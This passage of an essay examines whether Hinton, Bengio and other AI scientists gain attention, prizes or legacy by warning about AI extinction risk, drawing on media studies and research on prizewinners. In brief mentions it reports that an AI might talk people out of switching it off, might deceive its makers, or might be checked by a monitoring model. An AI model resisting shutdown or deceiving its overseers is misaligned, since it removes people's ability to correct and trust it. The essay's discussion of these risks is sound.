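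Broadcasters sometimes admit to using warnings about AI to hold an audience. In WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025), the host, Meghna Chakrabarti, told listeners that she had "done something a little wicked" by teasing them with the end of humanity, which she would get to later in the show. She then spent the opening on how neural networks learn, evidently believing that people would sit through it to hear about the threat.

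On Newsnight, most of the drama came from the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire. She repeated back to Hinton that 10 per cent did not seem an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans. He said yes, and she said "Wow… oh my God." When she asked how it could happen, he replied that there were so many ways that it wasn't worth speculating. He mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos an AI could cause just by talking to people only after she pressed him for an example. The next day, The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire’s eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collected posts that were largely about her reaction.

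Nick Holt, the documentary's director, told Creamer (2026), in *BTS*, that Channel 4 asked for a film about AI in 2024 and that his team decided early on to leave out anything technical and look for a human story. They found Hinton just after he had left Google. "We caught him at just the right moment," Holt said. TheWrap's *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review* notes, without criticizing him for it, that Holt spends almost no time on the benefits of AI. Hinton does talk about a wonderful future when newspapers ask him, so he comes across as gloomier in the film than he did in the Guardian. When Holt asks him near the end, in cruder words, whether we are all doomed, Hinton answers that it depends and that he really doesn't know.

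This doesn't rule out that Hinton shades what he says. After more than three years of interviews, he must know which sentence a producer will put at the top, and he still says it. If a colleague objects to the title or the blurb, he can truthfully answer that he didn't write it. But the evidence also fits a scientist who gives the same conditional answer every time, while producers leave out the condition.

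### Does alarm pay better than reassurance?

Many journalists would say that negative headlines obviously attract more readers, and one large set of experiments supports them, though the effect is small. Upworthy, an American website founded in 2012, became famous for its enticing headlines. Its editors would write several headlines for the same story, show them to visitors at random and see which drew the most clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, covering 53,699 headlines that Upworthy had shown about 205 million times. They counted the positive and negative words in each headline with a standard dictionary, and compared only headlines for the same story so that differences in subject wouldn't be mistaken for effects of wording.

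In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 per cent. The average click rate was only 1.39 per cent, so for every 100,000 people shown a headline, about 1,390 would click, and one more negative word would add about 32 clicks. Other features of a headline mattered far more. In one experiment on a story about cannabis, the most successful of the four headlines drew 62 per cent more clicks than the least successful.

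The direction of the effect is fairly certain. LMU's *A new take on an old adage* describes how teams in Munich and New York analysed the same data, submitted papers with almost identical results to the same journal in the same week, and then merged the papers. An error in the analysis is therefore unlikely, although both teams relied on data from one website and its readers.

The result applies only loosely to Hinton. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful", which are much milder than "extinction". More importantly, the experiments compared different headlines for one story. An editor could infer from them that "AI could kill us, says Hinton" will probably do slightly better than "Hinton hopeful about AI, with conditions", but not whether to interview Hinton or LeCun. A critic who thinks that scientists benefit from warning about AI needs evidence about whom editors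 choose to interview.

A sceptic can use negative words too. LeCun reassures people about AI by calling other people's predictions "ridiculously stupid" and "extremely destructive", and an editor can put either phrase in a headline. He may well get the same small boost in attention.

### Which experts the press quotes

Journalists were returning to the same few AI experts well before ChatGPT. Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* counted major news outlets' mentions, up to September 2019, of the 150 most cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. The ten most mentioned got 76.9 per cent of mentions in Britain and 70 per cent in the United States, and more than half of the academics in each country had none. Citation counts made no detectable difference to how often an academic appeared in the news.

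The researchers also interviewed technology journalists. One described finding somebody with "a plausible manner" who speaks well, then sticking with them for perhaps too long. Others admitted reusing quotations from other outlets, so one interview can appear in several places. These accounts largely support the suspicion of Laster and colleagues that journalists return to the same contacts. But the journalists chose people for being reliable and articulate, and none said they preferred pessimists.

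The strongest predictor of press attention in 2019 was a tie to industry. On average, academics with such a tie had 34.6 times as many mentions in Britain as those without, and 20.6 times as many in the United States, though the researchers warned that these estimates were very uncertain. The tie could bring attention, since companies have large press offices, but it could just as easily result from it, since companies like to hire people who are already famous. Still, these figures would have given a scientist who cared only about publicity a reason to stay at Google.

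Bengio received plenty of news coverage before he was known for warning about AI. The Conversation published an analysis of Canadian news in the spring of 2023 in which his name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders appeared more often. Few critics of AI appeared at all, and the most cited was the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had died in 2018. At the time of this coverage, reporters mostly wanted Bengio to explain an exciting Canadian success, so it is hard to argue that he needed to frighten people to get attention.

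Coverage of AI does seem to have become more negative since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) examined 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the launch. Software labelled about 49,000 sentences on AI by the kind of situation each described, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic. After the launch, coverage rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and writers linked AI with danger more often. Most earlier studies had found the coverage positive on the whole.

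This might be evidence that the press started to reward alarm, but Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to have found a cause. The collection ends on 31 May 2023, so it includes Hinton's month of interviews, and his warnings are part of what the three researchers measured. If more experts grow worried, even an editor with no preference for alarming stories will publish more warnings.

Other counts suggest that news coverage does not favour people who warn about AI. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 worked in the commercial technology industry. Reporters tended to present academics and campaigners as contrarians. The sample covers three months of one newspaper, and the figure is a poor measure of optimism because some people in the industry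 also warn about AI. Lüders, Promies and colleagues, in *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, found a better balance in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024, where scientists and businesspeople appeared nearly equally often. People who build AI still outnumbered people who study how it works, and independent assessments were scarce. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* describes coverage of AI as led by industry and generally positive.

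All these researchers sorted experts by employer, fame or type of knowledge, but none recorded whether an expert thought that AI might kill everyone, which is what a critic of Hinton needs to know. The best supported conclusion is that the press favors prominent people from the industry. Hinton was one for ten years before turning against what he had helped to build. That change of position, which he could announce only once, makes a better story than a lifelong enthusiast or a lifelong critic can offer.

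### What sceptics gain

LeCun has benefited from disagreeing with Hinton's warnings about AI. In May 2026 Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* was devoted to his advice to ignore the heads of AI companies, go to college and stop worrying about mass unemployment. It mentions that the Liberty Science Center was about to honour him at its annual Genius Gala as one of AI's "godfathers", a nickname he shares with Hinton. The center's chief executive, Paul Hoffman, explained that society doesn't make heroes of scientists as it does of musicians and athletes.

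Hinton hasn't written a popular book, but other sceptics have. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, who was his doctoral student, published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024. It grew out of a 2019 talk by Narayanan whose slides spread widely online. In 2025 the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. There are no public sales figures for these books either. TIME's 2023 list of the hundred most influential people in AI included Bender, Narayanan and Kapoor, along with Hinton and Bengio.

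*AI Snake Oil* and *The AI Con* have titles about as harsh as *Our Final Hour*. In the first, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that companies sell AI for tasks it can't do, especially predicting how individual people will behave. In the second, Bender and Hanna argue that promises of paradise and warnings of extinction are both hype that helps the companies. Both books warn about the people who sell AI, so their success suggests that readers like warnings of some kind but doesn't show that they prefer apocalyptic ones.

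Conferences invite them too. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote titled "Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?" in December 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research meetings. Bengio spoke at the same meeting about systems that might deceive their makers, and got unfriendly coverage for it, as Landymore relates in *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating*. A reporter for The Atlantic noted that Bengio hadn't mentioned the fake videos already in circulation and hadn't seriously addressed the harm chatbots do to some people's mental health. Such coverage isn't much of a reward, except to someone who values any publicity.

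A critic could test whether warning about AI brings scientists more attention by using a newspaper archive to count the interviews that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun gave each year before and after 2023. Hinton and Bengio began to warn and LeCun did not, but all three shared a Turing Award and profited from the AI boom, so much else would be equal. I expect Hinton would come out ahead, though part of his lead would come from the Nobel Prize he won in October 2024, which neither of the others won.

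## Nobel and Turing awards, and new work late in a career

Two months after Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics, strangers were asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced over the intercom that he was on board. The University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows* (2024) describes many requests to give interviews, appear on podcasts and read academic papers. Hinton said the fame would be useful when he talked about AI risks because "it will make people take me more seriously."

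A prize gives a scientist a platform because other people can rely on it instead of judging him themselves. A television producer, a senator's assistant or the organiser of an open letter can recognise the title "Nobel laureate" without following an argument about neural networks or knowing what the prize was for.

### What winners say when the cameras arrive

Within hours of Hinton winning the prize, an interviewer for the Nobel Prize website phoned him and asked whether it would make a difference. In the Nobel Prize's *First reactions* (2024), he hopes it will make him more credible when he says that language models "really do understand what they're saying". The website's editors summarised this as a hope that people would take his fears more seriously. But Hinton was talking about an argument with linguists who follow Noam Chomsky, and he connected the prize with the dangers of AI only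 in the later interview with his university.

In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton gave his *Banquet speech* (2024) at the Nobel dinner in Stockholm, before the Swedish royal family. He began with intelligent assistants that would raise productivity in almost every industry. He then warned of surveillance, phishing, new viruses and weapons that choose their own targets, and ended with the prospect of digital beings more intelligent than people, which he said was no longer science fiction. Four days earlier, in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he had said it was crazy to claim that everything will be fine and equally crazy to claim that AI will inevitably take over.

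John Hopfield, a physicist at Princeton, shared the prize with Hinton for related work. He was 91 and had signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, which Hinton had not. The day the prize was announced, he told reporters that he found recent advances in AI unnerving. His worries were similar to Hinton's, but he is probably less widely recognized. Hinton already had a public following as a critic of AI and wanted to use it. This suggests that a prize mostly multiplies the attention a scientist already attracts, although Hopfield may give few interviews simply because of his age.

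In March 2025 Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton won the Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards (University of Alberta, *Rich Sutton receives the 2024 ACM A.M. Turing Award*, 2025). They too used the occasion to criticise AI companies. Barto said that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was like opening an untested bridge (heise online, *Turing Award winners warn against current AI developments*). Sutton dismissed OpenAI's talk of superhuman AI as hype. Neither man predicted a catastrophe, and both expected AI to do the world good. They also attacked Donald Trump's planned cuts to research funding.

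Winning a major prize doesn't reliably lead scientists to warn about AI. In 2023, before his Turing Award, Sutton argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed humanity and shouldn't fear it, a view sharply opposed to Hinton's. LeCun, who received the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio in 2019, has not joined their warnings. In these cases, the winners expressed their existing views more loudly.

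### Signatures and officials

Organisers of open letters like to have laureates sign because reporters count them. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do. Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced it at the United Nations. A month later Hinton, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the physicists Frank Wilczek and John Mather joined Russell in signing the letter against superintelligence. Hinton also joined the scientists' call of October 2026 for a global body to contain AI.

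Signing a letter takes a few minutes, so a signature is weak evidence of how strongly a laureate feels. Signing also brings little attention, except to the two or three signatories whom reporters name, who nearly always include Hinton.

Governments had sought out the AI scientists before any of them had a Nobel. Bengio and Russell testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, and after Britain's AI safety summit that November, Bengio became chair of an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The Nobel brought Hinton some stranger invitations, including one to a webinar with Peace Prize laureates on whether AI should decide when to launch nuclear weapons. He thought AI shouldn't, but he has no more expertise in nuclear strategy than other well-informed people.

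### The warnings came first

Hinton was warning about AI before he won the Nobel Prize in 2024. In March 2023, while he still worked at Google, he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years away or less, though until recently he had thought it was 20 to 50 years away. He added that people needed to think hard about how to control machines that could improve themselves. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) reports that interview and notes that Bengio signed the pause letter the same month.

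Hinton's New York Times interview followed on 1 May. At the end of that month he and Bengio signed a 22-word statement, quoted in Fortune (2023), that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October he told the television programme 60 Minutes that he couldn't see a path that guaranteed safety. The Nobel committee announced the prize a year later, on 8 October 2024. *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man* (Confino, 2024), a profile published two days later, took most of its alarming quotations from 2023.

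His extinction estimate doesn't seem to have jumped after the prize either. He put the risk at 10 to 20 per cent in June 2024, four months before the prize, in a conversation with AI safety researchers. He told them that his own judgement was above 50 per cent and that he had lowered it to allow for colleagues who disagreed. He gave the same range on BBC radio that December, and the Guardian reported it as an increase on his earlier figure of 10 per cent.

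The hope of a Nobel probably doesn't explain Hinton's warnings, though he did care about the prize. In the 1980s he and Terry Sejnowski thought that their Boltzmann machine, an early kind of neural network, explained how the brain learns, and they agreed to split the money if only one of them won. But they expected the prize to be in physiology or medicine, and Hinton says he had no idea that anyone had nominated him for physics. Warning the public about neural networks would also be an unlikely way to seek a physics prize.

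Hinton told a reporter that the Nobel committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*. If so, his warnings did earn him prestige, which critics could cite as a motive. The official citation mentions only his discoveries and inventions. He may have meant the remarks of the physics committee's chair, who referred to public concern about AI when she announced the prize.

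Hinton and Bengio received the Turing Award in 2019, early enough for it to have motivated their warnings about extinction. But they continued ordinary research for nearly four years without campaigning on the subject. The award does help explain why reporters listened when they changed their minds.

### What prizes do to research

Studies of prizewinners mostly count their papers. For a 1967 paper, the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman interviewed 41 of 55 Nobel laureates and compared their output with that of a matched sample of scientists. The laureates published more at every stage of their careers, but their output fell after the prize because they took on new duties, and it fell most for those whose prestige had risen most. She also found that the prize strained working relationships, most of which ended soon afterwards. A later study of 198 laureates, *Do Nobel laureates change their patterns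 of collaboration following prize reception?*, partly conflicts with that finding, because the laureates took on fewer new co-authors after the prize and were more loyal to their old ones.

Laureates are usually old when they win, and most scientists slow down with age, so it's hard to tell how the prize itself affects their work. Borjas and Doran's *Prizes and Productivity* (a 2013 working paper, published in a journal in 2015) avoids this problem by studying the Fields Medal, the top award in mathematics, which goes only to people no older than 40. Luck partly decides who gets it, because the committee awards only a handful of medals every four years. The New York Times wrote that Oded Schramm would almost certainly have won if he had been born about three weeks later.

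Borjas and Doran compared 47 Fields medallists with 43 contenders, who had won other major mathematics prizes and whose early papers other mathematicians had cited heavily. Between the ages of 20 and 39, members of both groups published about 3.4 papers a year. After the medal, the winners published about 1.4 fewer papers a year than expected from the contenders' output. Their chance in any given year of producing work among the most cited 0.5 per cent in mathematics fell by 15.6 percentage points. About half of the fall in output came from winners trying unfamiliar subjects, often outside pure mathematics, where each paper takes longer to prepare.

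This is the best evidence that winning a major prize leads scientists to take up new work. It fits the picture of a celebrated scientist who moves into other people's subjects, but it doesn't make the move look vain, because taking up an unfamiliar branch of mathematics brings no television coverage. The two economists think the medal frees winners to study what they find interesting or worthwhile, including riskier problems.

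*Resting on Their Laureates?* (Bhattacharya, Bollyky and colleagues, 2023) compared 140 winners of the Nobel Prize in medicine with 176 winners of the Lasker Award, which is nearly as distinguished but much less famous. In the decade before the prize, the laureates published about one paper a year more than matched Lasker winners. Ten years after it, they published about one a year fewer, and their papers no longer drew on newer ideas than those of the Lasker winners. Bhattacharya and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the prize makes laureates ambassadors for science, so they spend time on committees, popular books and talks that they once spent in the laboratory. The economist Paul Samuelson, himself a laureate, made a similar point more harshly when he said that winners turn into "pontificating windbags".

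Bhattacharya and colleagues offer two other explanations. Laureates have less reason to keep proving an idea after a Nobel committee has endorsed it, and a burst of brilliant work may fade with or without a prize.

People win prizes near their best, so their later work is likely to do less well even if the prize has no effect. This is a serious problem for studies that compare winners only with themselves. In *Impact of major awards on the subsequent work of their recipients*, Nepomuceno, Bayer and Ioannidis (2023) counted citations to papers by the 72 science laureates of 2004 to 2013. They compared papers published in the three years up to the prize with those from the second to the fourth year after it, allowing both sets equal time to collect citations. The median change was a loss of 80.5 citations, and 45 of the 72 did worse, although the number of papers hardly changed. Zuckerman warned,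 in Oman Observer's *A nobel prize might lower a scientist's Impact*, against measuring productivity so simply, because some senior scientists leave their names off papers to help younger colleagues. Any decline may also be brief. Jichao Li and colleagues found that the impact of laureates' work dipped after the prize and soon recovered, according to Northwestern University (2020).

These studies didn't record what the winners said in public, so they can't show that prizes make scientists exaggerate. They do suggest that a Nobel draws people out of research and into public life. Even that pattern fits Hinton badly, because he had left his job and started warning 17 months before he won. The ten years of data are also weak evidence about him because they cover laureates who were still running laboratories, and he had already closed his.

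### Speaking outside one's field

People who dislike a laureate's opinions often reply that he doesn't understand the subject. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne called this epistemic trespassing, in which an expert in one field passes judgement on questions in another without the evidence or skills that its own experts have. The trespasser may be entirely honest, but he can't easily see what he is missing, and success in his own field makes him confident.

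"Nobel disease" is a joking name for a more extreme version, in which laureates take up ideas that most specialists reject. Linus Pauling, who won for chemistry, promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a treatment for colds and cancer. Kary Mullis, another chemistry laureate, denied that HIV causes AIDS. These examples don't show that the prize caused such beliefs, since plenty of scientists who never won anything also have odd ideas, and newspapers don't report them.

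Hinton warns about neural networks, and few people alive know more about how they learn. He can seem to be speaking outside his field because his Nobel Prize is in physics and he told the Nobel interviewer, "I don't do physics." How a network can acquire aims that nobody gave it is a question in his own field, and so, more or less, is whether it understands a sentence, though linguists would object. But whether such a system could defeat a society that wanted to stop it depends on armies, markets and governments, and mass unemployment is a subject for economists.

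In 2016 Hinton made a well-known mistake when he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. The software did get good at reading scans, but radiologists do more than that, and hospitals still want them. Hinton has since conceded that he spoke too broadly. His mistake shows that inventing a technology doesn't qualify a person to predict what it will do to a profession. It isn't evidence that fame made him gloomy, because he was enthusiastic about AI at the time.

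Ballantyne's argument applies to others besides Hinton. Many questions need evidence and skills from several fields, and nobody has mastered all the fields that bear on human extinction. A military historian who says that AI could never win a war is trespassing on computer science. LeCun is trespassing on the study of apes when he makes his argument about solitary orangutans. If the charge of trespassing lowers Hinton's credibility on the parts of the question outside his field, it should lower theirs too.

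The criticism that laureates speak outside their field applies better to the physicists who signed the letter against superintelligence. Wilczek, for example, won his Nobel for work on the force that binds quarks. Still, signing a warning that specialists drafted is less serious than inventing a theory in a field one doesn't know.

Hinton has no patience with boundaries between fields. He told the University of Toronto that a detective chasing a criminal doesn't stop at the state border. In Stockholm he gave the example of Alfred Wegener, a climatologist who argued that the continents move. Geologists dismissed Wegener because he wasn't one of them, but he was right. Outsiders who turn out to be wrong don't get into the textbooks, so his case is weak evidence of how often outsiders are right. Hinton himself warns young researchers that most of their contrarian ideas will be mistaken.

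Hinton was right about neural networks when most of his field was wrong, and he says he is "very good at ignoring what other people say". That history might make him slow to notice if he were wrong about extinction. But he lowered his estimate of the risk to allow for colleagues who disagreed, and he says that Roger Grosse, an AI safety specialist at Toronto, persuaded him to speak out.

### Why Hinton left Google

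Google hired Hinton in 2013, when it bought the company he had founded with two of his students. He turned 75 in December 2022. Paul reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* that Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was leaving, and later spoke to its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The New York Times published the news on 1 May. In *The godfather of AI*, Lazarus (2023) describes meeting him for an interview ten minutes after it appeared. Hinton said he had been unable to sleep for months.

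Hinton at first encouraged the story that he had quit Google to speak freely, saying so on Twitter while insisting that the company had acted very responsibly. Confino repeated that explanation when Hinton won the Nobel, and in October 2025 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was still presenting his departure as the start of a campaign.

By then he had contradicted it. In September 2025 he told the Financial Times that he left because he was 75, could no longer program as well as he used to, and had a lot of Netflix to catch up on (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘Godfather of AI’ says the technology will create massive unemployment*). He said that he wanted to stop after 55 years of hard work and that, since he was leaving anyway, he decided he could speak about the dangers.

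Hinton gave his fullest account of why he left that December. *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025) records him saying that he had always planned to retire at 75 and hadn't left just to speak freely, but had "timed it so that I could speak freely on May the 1st" to a New York Times reporter. He had already told Nikkei that he talked to his boss about both retiring at 75 and his fear of AI, and that he wanted to be free to speak in public.

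Hinton's statements "I left so that I could talk" and "I was leaving Google anyway" don't quite match, but they are compatible if he had already decided to retire at about 75 and then chose the month with the warning in mind. His 2023 tweet was also a reply to the suggestion that he had left in order to criticise Google, which he was keen to deny.

Whichever version is closest to the truth, he gave up less than the headlines implied, because he didn't abandon a career he wanted to continue. He also planned the announcement so that a major newspaper would carry it. Kampmark was therefore right to suspect that he chose his moment, but that doesn't show he was insincere.

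When Hinton won the Nobel, he said he didn't plan to do much more "frontier research" and would spend his time advocating for people to work on safety, the Canadian radio station CJME reported. He advises an institute at the University of Toronto that studies AI safety. He told Zhao that he was a bit old for research and that his mission was now to warn people. Hinton is open about having the kind of late second career that critics have in mind.

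### Bengio's change of research

Bengio was 58 and still directing a large research institute in Montreal when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For more than a decade, he had known the arguments that AI could be dangerous. He had read Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019, and one of his students, David Krueger, was very worried about the subject. Yet in those years Bengio thought machines that could escape human control were too far off to matter.

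He explained why in April 2026 to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast. He was working on making AI smarter, "and you want to feel good about your work". He added that it wasn't about money. This is motivated reasoning in the sense used here, and he says it made him too calm. The release of ChatGPT ended it, because he could no longer tell himself that the danger was remote, and he thought of his children. For a while he hoped somebody would prove him wrong, but when he talked to people who thought everything would be fine, their arguments didn't convince him.

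Since then, apart from policy work, he has spent nearly all his time developing Scientist AI at LawZero. A chatbot learns first to predict what a person would write next, and then to give answers that people rate highly. Bengio believes that both stages can leave it with goals nobody chose, such as pleasing the user at the expense of the truth. Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Companies could first use it to check another AI system's actions in advance and block any that were too likely to cause serious harm. He hopes to later turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it which action would probably achieve the user's goal safely.

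If wanting to feel good about his work made Bengio too calm in 2019, the same wish could now make him too worried, since his present work matters only if AI is dangerous. Wiblin said critics tell people like him and Bengio that they want to believe their safety work is important, an argument he finds unpersuasive and very frustrating. Bengio agreed that each argument needs an answer on its merits, and said that he and Wiblin might both be wrong and that he hoped they were. That is a reasonable reply to a critic, but it doesn't remove the pressure he described in himself.

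Bengio has less need to exaggerate than most people who warn, however. He told Wiblin that even a 1 per cent chance of everyone dying would be unacceptable to him. If 1 per cent is enough to justify his research, he gains little by claiming 20 per cent. He has also become more hopeful that his method can prevent accidental loss of control, and now thinks a worldwide dictatorship built on AI is probably the more likely disaster. A scientist who benefited from fear of runaway machines would be unlikely to announce a way to stop them, though one who wanted credit for the solution would have reason to.

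### What else they could have done

Neither man was facing obscurity, so only part of the attention each gets is due to his warnings. If the Nobel committee rewarded Hinton for his discoveries, he would have won without warning about AI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and won a share of the chemistry prize the day after Hinton won, gets plenty of interviews while talking mostly about what AI can do for science. As a hypothetical example, if Hinton gives sixty interviews a year but would give forty as an optimist about AI, his warnings account for twenty.

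Hinton could also have kept doing research. In December 2022, when he was 75, he published a proposal for training neural networks without the method that had made him famous. But he says he was losing his ability to program, and at that age a researcher can't expect many more discoveries. Warning about AI gave him a chance to be useful to a very large number of people, which research probably couldn't. That is a non-monetary incentive, and probably a stronger one for him than selfies, but a sincere person would feel it too.

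Bengio had better alternatives. He could have remained scientific leader of Mila, the Montreal institute he founded, instead of stepping down in 2025, or he could have joined any AI company he liked. He was among the most cited scientists in the world for work on making AI more capable, and demand for that work had never been higher. He has gained influence with governments and a research programme of his own, but critics think the project he took on may arrive too late to matter because the leading companies are moving so fast. When he spoke to Wiblin, he hadn't yet published the mathematics behind the project, and he thought this was one reason the companies didn't understand what he was doing.

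## Concern for how one will be remembered

Hinton is 78, and historians may write about him long after his death, so his place in history might matter more to him than another interview. Critics tend to assume that wanting to be remembered well pushes a scientist towards alarm. It could also push him to deny the risks, because the simplest way to be remembered well is to have invented something good.

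### The repentant inventor

An inventor who warns that his technology could end humanity is also claiming that it is one of the most important inventions in history. Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, describes a similar pattern he calls "criti-hype," in which critics accept promoters' claims about what a technology can do but turn the promised marvels into dangers. A Vice podcast episode about criti-hype applied the idea to fears that AI will kill everyone, and its introduction linked those fears to people who are selling something.

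Vinsel was mostly complaining about academics. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, which summarises a 2024 essay by Vinsel, he objects that scholars denounce the harms of technology in public and then study whichever new invention generates the most excitement, even if it isn't yet hurting anyone. That doesn't describe Hinton, whose belief in neural networks didn't come from advertising. A critic who wants to use Vinsel's idea against Hinton has to argue that Hinton overrates his own life's work, as inventors often do.

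Regret also makes an inventor's story better. In October 2023 Fortune compared Hinton's call for governments not to build battlefield robots with J. Robert Oppenheimer's efforts to restrain nuclear weapons after leading the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb. In 2024 Fortune described Hinton as "both Prometheus and Cassandra" and wrote that Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, had founded his prizes out of distress about his legacy. In Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), Hinton explains how a clever machine would talk people out of switching it off, then asks the reporter whether he should get one of Oppenheimer's hats.

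Nobel and Oppenheimer are weaker examples than they look. Nobel, if the story is true, repaired his name by giving away money and didn't campaign against dynamite. Joseph Rotblat left the atomic bomb project in 1944 for reasons of conscience, campaigned against nuclear weapons for half a century and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Yet far fewer people have heard of him than of Oppenheimer, who is famous mainly for building the bomb.

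### The pain of having done harm

An inventor who warns about AI implies that their work was important, but also that it may do terrible harm. Someone who wanted historians to admire both the importance and the effects of their work would say that AI is enormously powerful and will cure cancer.

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio argues that researchers' wish to have done good leads them to play down danger. He uses himself as the example, as he later did with Wiblin, and says he had been "somehow looking the other way" about catastrophe. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, and found some. It took him a month or two to admit to himself how good it was. He then shortened his estimate of how long machines would take to match people from decades or centuries to between 5 and 20 years,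 with 90 per cent confidence.

Yoshua Bengio argues that most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, and that this belief gives them the energy to carry on. Accepting that AI could be disastrous would make researchers question the value of their life's work, he says, so they brush the thought aside or look for a reassuring argument. He told Time that it was like believing you had acted well all your life and then hearing that you had been building a bomb.

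Bengio offers this partly to explain why brilliant colleagues who share his values disagree so strongly about the risk. He thinks biases probably still affect his own judgement, and he asks people with firm opinions on either side to examine the emotions behind those opinions.

His account is candid, but he wrote it after changing his mind, and people who change their minds often remember their old opinion as biased and their new one as clear-sighted. He also gives reasonable grounds for his earlier calm. In 2019 the systems in his laboratory were far less capable than people, and a researcher with no stake in the matter could easily have concluded that the danger was remote.

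Hinton described a similar resistance in 2023, when he was already warning the public about AI. He told the New Statesman that he believed what he was saying intellectually but not emotionally, because machines taking over was "too awful". Someone exaggerating for effect would be unlikely to volunteer this.

The press seems to prefer inventors who regret their work. On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline saying Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio denies saying this and says he was describing how hard it is, emotionally, for people who have built an identity around doing something useful. But Fortune quoted him as saying in the same interview, "You could say I feel lost." He may have been objecting to the link with his life's work, or the BBC may have misquoted him.

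The argument from denial also applies to LeCun, who has as much of his life invested in neural networks as the other two. But in 2019 he co-wrote an article in Scientific American dismissing fears of an accidental AI takeover, and most of his field would have agreed with it then, so his calm doesn't need a special explanation. He now has a different legacy at stake, because if language models turn out to be a dead end, people will remember him as the pioneer who was right to doubt them.

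### Which message serves a reputation best

A retired pioneer can celebrate his invention, keep quiet, express mild caution or warn of catastrophe. If he cared only about his reputation, he could ignore the possibility that everyone dies, because no one would be left to remember him. He would still have to consider disasters that people survive and futures without disaster. The invented scores below, which run from −10 to 10, represent how well people later think of him.

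| What he says | A disaster people survive | No disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrates | −10 | 5 |
| Keeps quiet | −5 | 4 |
| Expresses mild caution | 2 | 4 |
| Warns of catastrophe | 10 | −4 |

Suppose a scientist privately puts the chance of a survivable disaster at 20 per cent. Celebrating then has an expected score of 0.2 × −10 plus 0.8 × 5, or 2 points. Silence scores 2.2, mild caution 3.6 and a warning of catastrophe −1.2. Mild caution scores best for anyone who puts the chance between about 8 and 50 per cent. Below that range celebrating scores best, and above it a warning of catastrophe does. So with these scores, wanting to be remembered well wouldn't lead a scientist with little worry to warn of catastrophe, and it would make a fairly worried one sound less worried than he is.

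A critic could object that −4 is too harsh for a false alarm. If people forgive a false alarm completely, the −4 becomes a 4, and warning beats mild caution at every probability. It also beats celebrating for anyone who puts the chance above about 5 per cent. The objection depends on how people remember warnings that don't come true.

A public warning can damage how a scientist is remembered, but it doesn't always. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and many people now associate his name with failed prophecy. Few people mock Albert Einstein or Bertrand Russell for warning in 1955 that nuclear war could end the human race. Unlike Ehrlich, they described a danger without saying that it would definitely happen or when.

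In *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* (Common Dreams, October 2026), Hinton denies predicting extinction and compares the risk to that of a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing, which nobody would board. Since no outcome can prove such an estimate wrong, a false alarm should damage his reputation less than it damaged Ehrlich's. His opponents may still treat the estimate as a failed prediction. According to the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, Jensen Huang of Nvidia has already said that all Hinton's predictions have proved wrong and that his 10 to 20 per cent figure has no basis in science. Even a useful warning can look like a false alarm if people act on it. The programmers who repaired computers before the year 2000 got little thanks when nothing much went wrong.

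### Hinton on regret and credit

When Hinton first publicly expressed regret, he told the New York Times in 2023, "I console myself with the normal excuse," which was that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. His wording showed that he knew this would sound like an excuse.

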